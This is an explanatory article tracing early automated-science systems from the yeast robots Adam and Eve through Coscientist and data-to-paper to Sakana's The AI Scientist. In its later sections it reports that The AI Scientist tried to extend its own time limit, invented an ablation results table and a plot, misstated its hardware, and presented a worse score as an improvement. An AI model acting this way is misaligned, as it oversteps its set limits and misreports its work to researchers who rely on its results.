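# Why the first end-to-end AI scientist systems worked on machine learning

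## What is an end-to-end AI scientist system?

An AI scientist system is a computer program, usually built around a language model, that performs several linked steps of scientific research. It is end-to-end if it does every step from choosing an idea to writing up the result, including the experiment, with no person doing a step in between. The best-known early example is The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university partners released in August 2024. It does research in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from examples. Chemistry and biology have an older tradition of automating research with robots, and researchers in the two traditions often use the same words for different things.

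### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Developers train it rather than write its rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains that developers show a network of simple connected units an enormous number of examples, and a training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections when the network makes mistakes. A language model's basic training task is to predict the next piece of a text. After enough training, it can summarise an article or write working computer code. On its own, though, it only returns text, so it cannot open a file or run the code it has written.

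The software developer Simon Willison once collected 211 definitions of "agent" from people on Twitter. In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on a short one, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". For example, to repair a program that crashes, a language model first writes a request to see the file. Ordinary software around the model, called scaffolding, opens the file and adds its contents to the model's input. The model then writes a correction and a request to run the program again, and the scaffolding returns the new error message. This repeats until the program works or the loop reaches a limit. An AI scientist system may contain one such agent or many, with separate ones for reading papers, writing code and criticising the results.

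### The research cycle

Research starts from a *question*, such as why one strain of gut bacterium survives an antibiotic that kills its relatives. A *literature search* finds what is already known about it. The researcher then commits to a *hypothesis*, a specific answer that could turn out to be false, such as that this strain makes a protein that pumps the drug out of the cell. The *experimental plan* sets out how to test the hypothesis. In this case, the researcher would delete the gene for the pump, grow the altered and unaltered bacteria at six doses of the drug, keep three cultures of each, and decide beforehand how large a difference would count. During *execution*, a person or machine fills the plates and measures the growth overnight. *Analysis* determines whether the measurements support the hypothesis, the *write-up* reports the work in a paper, and in *review* other researchers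 look for mistakes and judge whether the paper deserves publication.

It is a cycle because the answer changes what comes next. If the bacteria survive without the pump, the researcher needs another hypothesis and another experiment. According to *Autonomous scientific discovery* (Guo, Di and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, the newer systems differ from software that automates isolated tasks because they use new evidence to make the next decision. Engineers call the process a closed loop when the system's own experimental results determine its next experiment and no person carries out a step.

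Descriptions of the cycle differ on whether it includes writing a paper. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) divides it into six stages and devotes the last two to scientific writing and producing a paper. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), Ross King, who led the work on two early laboratory robots, describes a seven-step cycle for an automated laboratory that doesn't include a paper. It starts with a representation of current knowledge, continues with choosing, running and analysing an experiment, and ends with an updated representation, from which the cycle starts again.

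### Computational and wet-lab experiments

Seven of the eight steps in the antibiotic study consist of reading, writing, calculating and judging. Only execution requires physical work, which takes place in a wet lab, a laboratory where people or robots handle cells, chemicals or other samples.

A computational experiment runs entirely on a computer. For example, a machine learning researcher might suspect that a small image-recognition network would make fewer mistakes on rare animals if its early training included more pictures of them. The plan is a script that trains ten networks the usual way and ten the new way. Running the script carries out the experiment and produces a file of error rates. The trained networks are themselves the object of study, whereas a computer model of a bacterium leaves open whether real bacteria behave as the model does.

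A single subject can include both kinds of experiment. For example, a biologist who re-analyses published measurements of gene activity works entirely at a computer, although someone else first had to make those measurements in a wet lab.

Mistakes can do more harm when a system runs physical experiments. King observes that a false sentence from a language model is undesirable, whereas a wrong command to a laboratory can break equipment, waste scarce materials or endanger someone. Physical experiments can also take longer to show whether the system was right. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that in mathematics and in the search for better programs, a computer can check a candidate answer at negligible cost, often at once, while each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

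### Tools, self-driving laboratories and systems that link the steps

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein, is probably the most famous scientific AI, and it performs one step of the research process. Its public database holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, but a person still decides which protein matters, what its shape might explain and how to test the explanation.

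A self-driving laboratory does more of the work but has a narrower scope. Its software selects physical experiments within a set domain, runs them with robots and analyses the results. It differs from plain laboratory automation because the software chooses the next experiment. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) distinguishes robotic laboratories, which carry out predefined operations, from self-driving ones, in which each result changes the experiment that follows. The software typically tries to optimise a quantity, such as the yield of a reaction, by searching combinations of ingredients and conditions within limits that people set in advance.

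The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, works this way on inorganic materials. Scientific American's 2026 feature *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes a night there. Robots mix powders, bake them in ovens and scan the products with x-rays, and each result informs the next experiment. When a rack jams or an ingredient runs out, the work stops and an alert wakes a graduate student, who tries to fix the problem from bed using the laboratory's cameras.

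Whether that student disqualifies the A-Lab as a self-driving laboratory depends on the definition. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) divides self-driving laboratories into five levels, modelled on those for cars, from assisted operation to full autonomy, so a laboratory can be called self-driving and still rely on people. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) reserves the name for full autonomy and cites the A-Lab as a demonstration of it, which is hard to reconcile with the alerts at night. King's definition is more practical. He requires the laboratory to choose, run and analyse its own experiments within a defined domain, but allows people to repair it.

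In a looser arrangement, called lab in the loop, a system proposes experiments, people or robots run them, and the system analyses the data. Unlike a closed loop, a lab in the loop may have a technician at the bench for every experiment. Some researchers also use the phrase for the A-Lab.

An end-to-end system covers more of the research process than AlphaFold or the A-Lab. It has to find a question worth asking, check whether anyone has already answered it, and explain the result to readers. A laboratory that optimises a reaction doesn't need to do any of these things. An end-to-end system can work without robots, as The AI Scientist does.

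### King's classes and levels

King sorts scientific AI into four overlapping classes:

- An *AI scientific assistant* supports activities such as literature search or data analysis under close human direction.
- An *agentic scientific system* plans and executes computational research in many steps, and need not interact with the physical world.
- A *self-driving laboratory* runs physical experiments autonomously within a defined domain.
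- An *AI Scientist*, with a capital S, integrates knowledge, hypotheses, experimental design, execution and interpretation, and revises its hypotheses in the light of what it finds.

Later, the same survey replaces the assistant class with "predictive scientific AI", with AlphaFold as the main example, and leaves the other classes essentially unchanged.

King classifies The AI Scientist as an agentic system, despite its name. He argues that completing a research workflow on a computer does not by itself automate empirical science, and he says the system's main limitation is that it works only in software and simulation. This fits poorly with his own definition of an AI Scientist, which allows "the physical or computational execution of experiments". A better reason, which appears in his table of examples, is that the system only partly revises its ideas. The only entry he labels an integrated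 AI Scientist is Adam, a yeast-genetics robot from his own group.

Alongside the classes King proposes six levels of autonomy, which describe how much people intervene in the scientific process.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No scientific autonomy | Performs only the calculations, searches or conversions that someone requests | Form the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
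| 1: Task autonomy | Performs one bounded task, such as analysing a dataset | Define the task, supply the inputs, interpret the result |
| 2: Workflow autonomy | Links several tasks and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the programme, and repeatedly select, approve or pass on information |
| 3: Closed-loop autonomy | Selects and runs experiments, analyses them and updates a model within a fixed question | Set the objective, the available actions and the limits |
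| 4: Research-programme autonomy | Forms its own subsidiary questions and hypotheses, runs experiments and reports conclusions across a broad domain | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5: Open-ended scientific autonomy | Identifies important problems, invents concepts and methods, and runs long programmes | Do not intervene in the process of discovery |

A self-driving laboratory fits the description of Level 3 almost exactly. The levels don't measure merit. King notes that important discoveries can come from Level 3 systems, and that even full autonomy at Level 5 doesn't guarantee correct or worthwhile results. He wants capability, reliability and scientific significance reported separately.

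*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey with a five-level scale from L0 to L4, instead ranks systems mainly by who checks the work. It places The AI Scientist at L2, where the AI executes and humans verify, because people must still judge whether its results are valid and new. L3 would require credible results without routine human checking, however many steps the program performs. Tie and colleagues had called the same system the first fully autonomous loop for generating papers. That does not really contradict the L2 rating, because their survey classifies systems by the steps they perform, not by whether people can rely on the results unchecked.

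### Which came first?

An invented example shows how much hangs on the definition. Imagine three machines that appear ten years apart.

Barley, the oldest, is a greenhouse robot. It chooses a fertiliser mixture, doses seedlings, photographs their growth and uses the result to choose the next mixture. A botanist writes up the findings. Pixel, which came ten years later, is a program that invents changes to small image-recognition networks, trains the networks, analyses the errors and writes complete papers. Its makers chose the topic, and they publish only the best of its forty drafts. Almanac, the most recent, works on public weather records for a year without human help once somebody has switched it on. It picks its own questions, tests its answers by calculation and stores the conclusions in a database, but it never writes a paper or touches a physical object.

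Which end-to-end AI scientist system came first depends on the definition of "end-to-end". Barley was first if the research must include a physical experiment, Pixel if it must produce a paper, and Almanac if it must be done without human help.

An end-to-end AI scientist system does everything from idea to written result, with no person doing a step in between. The experiment may take place in a computer, and people may set a topic beforehand or choose among finished drafts afterwards. Pixel qualifies under this definition. A stricter rule about human help would leave very few systems to discuss. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) compared what people had supplied to a range of earlier research systems. Each had at least one of the following: a problem that people chose, a dataset or search space that people built, an objective that a program could score,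 a fixed stopping point, or a person who corrected the science. Even Gusev and Bernal Neira's own agents, which received no scientific ideas, worked within a scope that they had set.

The definition favours computational fields, because it asks for a paper and accepts an experiment in software. But it favours every computational field, and the systems that claimed to automate the whole research cycle were not spread evenly across them. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, most attempts since 2024 to automate the whole cycle have been in machine learning or data analysis. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), the later journal account of The AI Scientist, presents that system as the first to automate the entire process. It explains the choice of field by saying that machine learning experiments "typically occur entirely on the computer".

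Computational physics experiments and mathematical proofs don't need a laboratory either, so something else must have drawn the builders to machine learning. They were machine learning researchers themselves, which makes it hard to tell whether they started with the research that was easiest to automate or the research they already knew how to do.

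## Was machine learning really the first field they targeted?

Machine learning was a late target for automated science. The earliest discovery programs worked on chemistry, and a robot chose and ran its own biology experiments twenty years before The AI Scientist appeared. The first language-model agents to run laboratory experiments also worked on chemistry. The AI Scientist can still be called first in a narrower sense, depending on exactly what it automated.

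King traces the field back to DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s and 1970s. It inferred the structure of molecules from mass spectrometry, a technique that breaks molecules up and weighs the pieces. Another program, BACON, rediscovered known scientific laws by searching tables of measurements for ratios and products that stayed constant. Both programs analysed data that people had already collected. By King's account, Jan Żytkow and colleagues were the first to let an AI system control laboratory equipment directly, in 1990. King's group later built a robot that ran whole cycles of research.

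### The yeast robot of 2004

*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) described a machine that worked out what yeast genes do. According to the *Supporting Online Material* for the 2009 study of Adam, this machine was an earlier, semi-automated robot, whose experiments the team later programmed Adam to repeat. Many accounts, including King's recent survey, nevertheless call the 2004 machine Adam.

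Yeast has about 6,000 genes, and researchers can obtain strains that each lack one of them. Many genes carry the instructions for an enzyme, a protein that drives a particular chemical reaction. A strain that lacks an important enzyme may fail to grow on a basic medium. Adding the right chemical can make up for the missing reaction, so the chemicals that restore growth indicate which reaction has stopped.

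*Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project* (Craven, 2009), a set of university lecture slides, gives the example of a yeast strain without the gene YPR060C. The strain doesn't grow on the basic medium, either alone or with the chemical chorismate added. It does grow with added prephenate, which yeast normally makes from chorismate. The missing gene therefore probably codes for the enzyme that turns chorismate into prephenate.

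The robot's software contained a model of these reactions, written in the logic programming language Prolog. *The Robot Scientist Project* (King, Young and colleagues, 2005) explains that the software used two kinds of inference, deduction and abduction. Deduction produced predictions, for example that a strain won't grow if it can't make the amino acid tryptophan. Abduction produced possible explanations, for example that a strain isn't growing because it can't make tryptophan. Such an explanation needs a test, because the strain could lack something else. Every hypothesis had the same simple form, that a certain gene codes for the enzyme behind a certain reaction.

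The software then looked for the cheapest way to eliminate all the hypotheses except the correct one. Computing the ideal sequence of experiments would take too long, so it used an approximation. For each available experiment *t*, it estimated the total cost of starting with that experiment:

$$C_t + p(t)\,\bar{C}\,J(H_{\text{growth}}) + (1-p(t))\,\bar{C}\,J(H_{\text{no growth}})$$

Here $C_t$ is the price of the experiment and $\bar{C}$ is the average price of the others. The probability of growth, $p(t)$, is the combined probability of all the hypotheses that predict growth. $H_{\text{growth}}$ and $H_{\text{no growth}}$ are the hypotheses that would survive each result. $J$ estimates how many more experiments it would take to single out one of the survivors:

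$$J(H) = \sum_{h \in H} p(h)\,\lceil -\log_2 p(h) \rceil$$

For example, suppose that four hypotheses are equally likely and that further experiments cost £100 on average. The first option costs £30, and two of the four hypotheses predict growth. Either result leaves two hypotheses, which one more experiment can separate, so the expected total is £130. The second option costs £10, but just one hypothesis predicts growth. Three times out of four it leaves three hypotheses, which need about two more experiments, so the expected total is £160, which makes it the worse choice even though the experiment itself is cheaper.

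The team tested the robot on gene functions that biologists already knew. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* describes a task with eight genes and nine chemicals, the most expensive of which cost more than 900 times as much as the cheapest. Running all 360 possible experiments would have taken the robot over 180 days, but the team limited it to five rounds, or ten days. In each round it prepared the cultures, measured their growth, discarded the hypotheses that the results contradicted and chose what to test next. The 2004 study reports that the robot's strategy cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. Nine graduate computer scientists and biologists also tried the task, and Craven quotes the finding that the best of them did not differ significantly from the robot in the number of rounds needed.

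A technician still had to move the trays in and out of the incubators, but according to King and colleagues, no person contributed intellectually to designing the experiments or interpreting the data. By 2004, a machine could already do the reasoning for a narrow kind of biology experiment, though it had not yet found anything new.

### Adam

In 2009 the group reported Adam, a more fully automated robot whose task was to discover things nobody knew. It investigated orphan enzymes, which are enzymes that yeast appears to have but whose genes biologists have not identified.

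Pure logic was too slow for a model covering about 1,200 genes, so Adam also compared yeast genes with those of other species. The *Supporting Online Material* describes how Adam first used its logical model to find orphan reactions whose loss should affect growth. It then looked up genes in other organisms that code for the class of enzyme each reaction needs, and searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Similar genes often share an ancestor and a function, so each match gave Adam a hypothesis about which yeast gene codes for the enzyme.

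To test a hypothesis, Adam chose chemicals within two reactions of the enzyme in question. It grew normal yeast and the strain without the gene, each with and without the added chemical, and repeated every combination 24 times on a plate. Statistical software then checked whether the chemical changed the growth of the two strains by different amounts, as it should if the hypothesis was correct.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Craven reports that the experiments gave statistically significant support to 12 hypotheses that had no earlier evidence. For six others, the researchers found good evidence in the literature that Adam's database had missed, and they treated these as a useful check on the method. They also tested three of Adam's conclusions by hand, all about genes for the same enzyme, and the results agreed with Adam's.

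Adam probably made at least one mistake. It concluded that the gene BCY1 codes for the enzyme glutaminase, and all 11 chemicals it tried affected growth as this hypothesis predicted. But other researchers had good evidence that BCY1 helps to control other enzymes, and that role may be enough to explain the results. Adam's model didn't include such control mechanisms, so Adam could not have proposed this explanation.

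When Adam repeated the 2004 task, it did slightly better than the earlier robot, and this time the cycle ran automatically. The researchers still chose the overall question and wrote the paper. Adam produced a detailed logical record of its experiments but could not turn it into an article.

Its builders also chose their subject with automation in mind. In Scientific American, they described functional genomics, the study of what genes do, as an area of biology "that lends itself to automation". Researchers had already made the yeast strains, and an instrument could record growth as a number. So long before The AI Scientist, even researchers who wanted to do laboratory biology were choosing a field partly because a machine could handle it.

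### Eve

The group's next robot, Eve, searched for drugs. In *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015), Eve screened a collection of compounds, repeated the tests on any that looked promising, and then used the results to predict which untested compounds would work.

The tests used yeast strains in which researchers had replaced one of the yeast's genes with the equivalent gene from a parasite or a human. A good candidate slows the growth of the strains with the parasite gene but not the strain with the human gene. Eve fitted an equation that predicted a compound's activity from its chemical structure. It then chose compounds with high predicted activity or high uncertainty, tested them, and fitted the equation again. In one demonstration, it started with results for 4,800 compounds and ran three more rounds, each testing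 96 compounds that the software had selected.

Adam looked for the gene that codes for a particular enzyme, while Eve looked for the compounds with the best scores. Eve's equation could be useful without explaining why a compound worked. For this reason, King regards Adam as the ancestor of AI scientists and Eve as the ancestor of self-driving laboratories such as the A-Lab.

Eve made its best-known finding by testing every drug in a collection of about 1,600, rather than through this learning cycle. Williams and colleagues found that TNP-470, which other researchers had investigated as a cancer drug, blocks an enzyme in a malaria parasite. The parasite's enzyme was about 1,000 times more sensitive to the drug than the human version. The researchers considered the collection too small for intelligent selection, and their evidence that such selection saves money came from simulations based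 on recorded results.

People also did more of the work than the name "robot scientist" suggests. They defined the problem, engineered the yeast and kept the machine supplied. Some of Eve's programs did not yet connect to each other, so people had to start them by hand between stages.

### Chemistry with language models

Language models made it possible to instruct a laboratory system in ordinary English. Coscientist, from Carnegie Mellon University, was one of the first systems to work this way. *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023) described it in a preprint dated 11 April 2023, four weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the model it ran on. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) presented the full study that December.

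GPT-4 acted as a planner that could search the web, run Python code, look up technical documentation or start an experiment. In the main test, the researchers asked it to carry out two well-known reactions, the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings, which use a palladium catalyst to join carbon-based molecules. They gave it a robot that dispenses liquids and a plate of possible ingredients, some of which suited only one of the reactions.

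Coscientist read about the reactions online, selected the ingredients, calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's program. The first version of the program used the wrong name for a command that controlled the heating and shaking unit. Coscientist then checked the documentation and corrected the program, which ran successfully. Chemical analysis found the intended product of each reaction.

The researchers had to move the plates by hand, and Boiko assisted with and oversaw the experiments. The team says that no person made decisions during the couplings. In a simpler test, identifying coloured liquids from how they absorb light, the system needed a hint about how to approach the problem.

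The couplings tested whether Coscientist could carry out known chemistry, so they didn't require it to use the result of one reaction to plan the next. To test that, the researchers set up a separate game in which it had 20 attempts to find the conditions that gave the highest yield. Its choices improved as the game went on, and it found better conditions than a standard optimisation method. But the yields came from published datasets that covered every available combination, so no new reactions took place. Coscientist also had no part in choosing the research question and did not write a paper.

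A second chemistry agent, ChemCrow, appeared as a preprint in the same month. Bran, Cox and colleagues (*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, 2024) built it by connecting GPT-4 to 18 expert-designed tools. ChemCrow planned and carried out the synthesis of an insect repellent and three catalysts. MLAgentBench, a set of tests for agents that run machine learning experiments, followed in October 2023, according to Tie and colleagues. Chemists had already connected language models to real laboratory equipment by then.

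### Papers from existing data

The most serious challenge to the claim that machine learning came first is a system called data-to-paper. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues) presented it in April 2024, four months before The AI Scientist. Given a dataset and a description of it, the system could choose a question, analyse the data and write a complete paper in about an hour.

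The system divides the work into 17 steps. At each step, a language model receives instructions and the relevant results from earlier steps. Ordinary software checks its output for common errors and sends back any problems to fix. At some steps, a second language-model agent also reviews the output. The system runs the analysis code and searches a database for papers to cite. Its later version also lets readers trace each number in the results to the line of code that produced it.

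The researchers first gave the system two datasets and let it choose its own goals. One dataset held 253,680 responses to a US health survey, and the other recorded Twitter interactions between members of Congress. The system wrote five papers on each. The researchers checked all ten and found eight sound apart from minor wording problems. Of the remaining two, one drew conclusions that its analysis did not support, and one contained a faulty analysis.

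They then gave the system the goals and data of two published medical studies, to see whether it would reach the same results:

- The first study examined a change in the treatment of newborn babies. All ten of the system's papers analysed the data correctly, but two contained errors of interpretation.
- The second compared several ways of predicting how far to insert a breathing tube into a child. With the original goal, which called for many predictive models, 90% of the papers had errors. When the researchers asked for fewer models, the error rate fell to between 10 and 20%.

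Ifargan and colleagues conclude that the system is reliable in 80 to 90% of cases when the goal is simple. For the breathing-tube study, two or three short comments from a person were enough to produce accurate papers even with the original goal.

These are good results for the models of the time, but they depended on careful preparation. The researchers refined their descriptions of the datasets through trial runs. Even in "autopilot" mode a user approved each step, and in one case the researchers restarted a run three times because its goal was too similar to an earlier one. If the system's analysis turned up something odd, it could mention this in the paper but couldn't investigate further.

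More importantly for the question of which field came first, it did not produce the data for the projects it chose itself. People had already carried out the health survey and recorded the politicians' tweets. It came closest to running its own experiments in the breathing-tube study, where it trained and compared predictive models, but people had chosen that study's goal.

### Machine learning systems from August 2024

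*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes its system as the "first fully automated and scalable pipeline for end-to-end paper generation". It contrasts this with earlier work in materials science and biology, which kept to well-understood domains and did not write manuscripts. That comparison is fair to the robot scientists Adam and Eve but less convincing against data-to-paper, which wrote manuscripts and could choose its own questions. The stronger distinction is that The AI Scientist could generate new measurements by training models to test its ideas.

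Several systems for machine learning research followed. Some cover the whole process, while others rely on a person for the idea or don't write the paper.

| System | Date | Steps it covers |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | August 2024 | Idea, code, experiments, paper and automated review |
| Agent Laboratory | January 2025 | Literature review, experiments and report, starting from a person's idea |
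| Curie | February 2025 | Design and execution of experiments to answer a given question |
| CodeScientist | March 2025 | Ideas, experiment code, experiments and report |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | April 2025 | Idea to paper, with several lines of experiment explored in parallel |
| AI-Researcher | May 2025 | Literature review, ideas, code, experiments and paper |
| DeepScientist | September 2025 | Long-running search for methods that beat existing ones, through to the paper |
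| freephdlabor | October 2025 | Idea to draft paper, with a person able to guide the work |

*AutoResearch AI* gives The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory the same L2 rating as the original AI Scientist.

### How much of the claim is true?

The claim that AI scientists began with machine learning is true of one kind of system, a language-model pipeline that comes up with an idea, generates its own experimental data and writes the paper. No earlier system described here did all three. Adam produced new data and findings, but on a question that people had set, and it wrote no papers. Coscientist ran physical experiments that people requested. Data-to-paper went from question to manuscript using existing data.

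The claim depends on each part of that definition. Without the requirement for new data, data-to-paper has the better case for being first, and the first fields would be public health and politics. Without the requirement for a paper, yeast genetics was ahead of machine learning by many years, so the claim is false for automated science as a whole. The paper is arguably the least important requirement scientifically, since Adam's findings about yeast would be just as true if nobody had written them up.

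Still, the systems that meet the definition do differ from earlier ones. Adam could propose only one type of hypothesis, and moving it to another area of biology would have required a new model and perhaps new equipment. A language model can propose many kinds of experiment and write the code for them. In machine learning, running that code is the experiment, whereas Coscientist's code still needed a robot, plates of chemicals and someone to move them.

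## How did The AI Scientist take a machine learning project from idea to paper?

The 2024 version of The AI Scientist began every project with a template, a small folder of code that already ran a simple machine learning experiment. The system came up with a change to the experiment, edited the code, ran it and wrote a paper about the results. A second version, released in April 2025, writes its own starting code. It produced the three papers that Sakana AI and its university partners sent to human reviewers.

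### The three templates

The researchers adapted the three templates in *The AI Scientist* from code that other people had published online.

| Template | What the code trains | Data | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D diffusion | A small network that generates points on a flat surface | Four shapes: a circle, a line, two crescent moons and a dinosaur | How closely the generated points match the real shape |
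| Language modelling | A small language model that predicts text | The works of Shakespeare and two collections of Wikipedia text | Prediction error on text the model hasn't seen |
| Grokking | A small network that does arithmetic | Four sets of artificial arithmetic problems | Prediction error, and training steps needed to reach perfect accuracy on new problems |

In grokking, a neural network learns its training examples but keeps failing on new ones until, much later, its accuracy on them suddenly rises. The template reproduces this with modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. This template suits open questions, such as what shortens the delay, whereas the other two are mostly suited to improving a score.

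A diffusion model generates data by removing noise. Many image generators work this way, but the template uses single points instead of images. During training, the code takes a real point $x_0$, for example from the outline of the dinosaur, and mixes it with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as the step $t$ increases, so later steps contain more noise. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and predicts $\varepsilon$. To generate new points, the code starts with pure noise and uses the network's predictions to remove the noise a little at a time. If training has gone well, 10,000 random points end up in the shape of a dinosaur.

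The main score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the real points, with density $p$, and the generated points, with density $q$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \int p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx$$

The KL divergence is zero when the generated points match the real shape exactly and grows as they miss parts of it, so lower is better. The code estimates it from samples. The full script, which Yamada and colleagues reproduce, trains one network on each shape for 10,000 steps and saves the KL divergence, the prediction error and two running times.

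People settled much of each project in advance by preparing a template. They picked the subject, datasets, starting network and measurements, and ran the unmodified code to give the system a baseline for comparison. They also supplied one or two example ideas and a blank paper with section headings. The prompt specified that no other datasets or resources would be available. Within these limits, the system could rewrite any of the code, and it often added measurements and plots of its own.

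### Ideas and the novelty check

The system prompts a language model to act as an "ambitious AI PhD student" and propose the next idea, given the template's code and all the ideas so far. Yamada and colleagues show the start of a run on grokking, where the researchers' own example was to vary the batch size (the number of training examples that the network processes at once). The model then proposed varying the size of the network, comparing two training algorithms, skewing the training data towards small numbers, and adding noise to the inputs. Each entry in the archive of ideas has a title, an experimental plan and the model's own scores out of ten for interestingness, feasibility and novelty.

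In the original design, the archive could also include review scores from finished papers, so that earlier results would influence later ideas. In practice, the researchers generated ideas without waiting for the reviews, which let them run many projects in parallel. They noticed no drop in quality, but new ideas could not build on the results of earlier projects.

The system then checks whether anyone has already done the work. It searches Semantic Scholar, an online database of research papers, up to ten times, reading the abstracts of the top ten results each time. The system prompts the model to be "a harsh critic for novelty". On the grokking template, OpenAI's GPT-4o passed all 51 of its ideas, while Meta's Llama 3.1 passed 36. Each model judges its own ideas, so these pass rates are weak evidence of which model is more original.

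Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the system can still write a whole paper without noticing that its idea is old. They also describe a case in which the system's idea came first, and a human team later published a well-received study of a very similar idea and carried it out better.

### Experiments and repairs

For each idea that passes, the system plans up to five experiments. Aider, an open-source coding assistant that lets a language model edit existing files, changes the template's main script, and the system runs the script with a fixed command. If the script crashes or takes longer than two hours, Aider receives the error message and has up to four attempts to fix it. If the script succeeds, Aider reads the results, adds notes to a journal and decides what to change for the next experiment. After the last experiment, Aider edits the plotting script and writes a description of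 each figure.

The researchers had forgotten to create the results folder in the grokking template, and The AI Scientist found and fixed this mistake in every run that produced a paper. Its unrestricted access to the code also caused problems. When some experiments exceeded the time limit, it tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it saved a copy of the network at every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage.

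### The write-up

Aider next fills in the blank paper, written in LaTeX, a typesetting language common in machine learning. It writes the introduction, background, methods, experimental setup, results and conclusion in that order. It writes the related work section last, searching Semantic Scholar up to 20 times for papers to compare with its own. A final pass removes repetition. Ordinary software then turns the LaTeX into a PDF and sends any errors back to Aider. An automated reviewer scores the finished paper.

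The 2024 version could not view its figures, so it described them from its notes. It also needed firm instructions to report only results it had observed. An early prompt told it always to include ablation studies, which are experiments that remove or change one component at a time to find out what each contributes. When it hadn't run any, it sometimes invented a whole table of results.

### An example: "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising"

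The researchers examined one paper in detail. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced it from the diffusion template, starting with an idea from the sixth round of idea generation. A diffusion model has to capture both the overall shape of the data and its fine detail. The system proposed splitting the network into two branches, one for each, and letting the model learn how much weight to give each branch at each stage of noise removal. The system rated its idea 9 for interestingness and 8 for both feasibility and novelty.

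The template's network predicts the noise directly from the point $x$ and the step $t$. The system replaced it with a weighted sum:

$$\hat\varepsilon = w_1(t)\,G(x,t) + w_2(t)\,L(Ux,t), \qquad w_1(t)+w_2(t)=1$$

Branch $G$ handles overall shape, and branch $L$ handles detail. Layer $U$ turns the point's two coordinates into four numbers before they reach $L$. A small extra network calculates the weights from $t$. The system improved this network after disappointing early results.

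The code had a subtle mistake. The detail branch used only the first two of the four numbers from $U$, so the expansion had no real effect.

On the dinosaur, the new design reduced the KL divergence by 12.8%, from 0.989 to 0.862. The researchers checked the main figures in the paper against the experiment's logs, and they matched. On the two moons, the KL divergence got slightly worse, rising from 0.090 to 0.093, but the system reported this as a "3.3% improvement". The template as supplied trains only one network per shape, so a difference of 0.003 may be due to chance.

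The system also wrote that it had used V100 graphics processors. It had no information about its hardware, and the machines actually had H100s, a newer model. It also guessed the version of its main software library. The 11-page paper cited only nine sources, and in places it referred to a version of the method as "Run 2", a label from the experiment's log.

The researchers thought the method might work for a different reason from the one in the paper. Nothing in the design forces one branch to handle overall shape and the other to handle detail. They suggested that it resembles a mixture of experts, a known technique in which several smaller networks share the work and another part of the model decides how much to rely on each. The method might also work simply because two branches make a larger network than one. The researchers suspect that size may explain the results in another of the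 system's papers, on language modelling, and say the system generally struggles to make comparisons that control for it.

The AI Scientist paper compares the system's performance to that of an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea competently but can't fully explain why it works. That seems fair for the coding and the experimental plan. It is generous for the reporting, because a beginner would probably catch the error over whether 0.093 is higher than 0.090.

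### How many ideas became papers

A run of about 50 ideas took roughly 12 hours on a machine with eight H100s, at around $10 to $15 per finished paper. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the best papers, the results were:

| Template | Ideas | Judged novel | Finished experiments | Completed papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D diffusion | 51 | 49 | 38 | 38 |
| Language modelling | 52 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
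| Grokking | 51 | 47 | 25 | 25 |

Yamada and colleagues later counted 37 diffusion papers instead of 38. In all three runs, the novelty check removed few ideas, and most of the ideas that were lost failed because Aider couldn't get the experiments to work. Claude always produced a paper once the experiments had finished, but GPT-4o finished the experiments for 30 ideas on the language template and completed only 16 papers, because it often wrote LaTeX that would not compile.

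A paper counts as completed if it compiles into a valid PDF, even if its content is wrong or unfinished. The researchers highlighted ten papers as examples, and two of the four on grokking had no related work section. One of those two also contained an invented plot. On the language template, some ideas got impressive scores by accidentally giving the model access to the text it was supposed to predict. *The AI Scientist* advises readers to treat the papers as hints of promising ideas and to check the code before trusting any result.

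### The version without templates

*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) explains that the first version often led to "short-sighted experimentation". That version carried out its plan one step after another, so an unlucky early choice affected everything that followed. The second version can return to an earlier step and try a different approach.

It also starts from a broader question. People give it a topic, and it writes a proposal much like the abstract of a paper, searching the literature as it goes. A language model then writes the first experiment from scratch. Each attempt becomes a node in a tree, and each node stores the attempt's code, results, plots and any errors. The system can repair a node that failed or try to improve one that worked, and it runs several attempts at the same time. A model that can interpret images checks the plots, and the system treats a node with a misleading or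 unlabelled plot as faulty even if its code ran.

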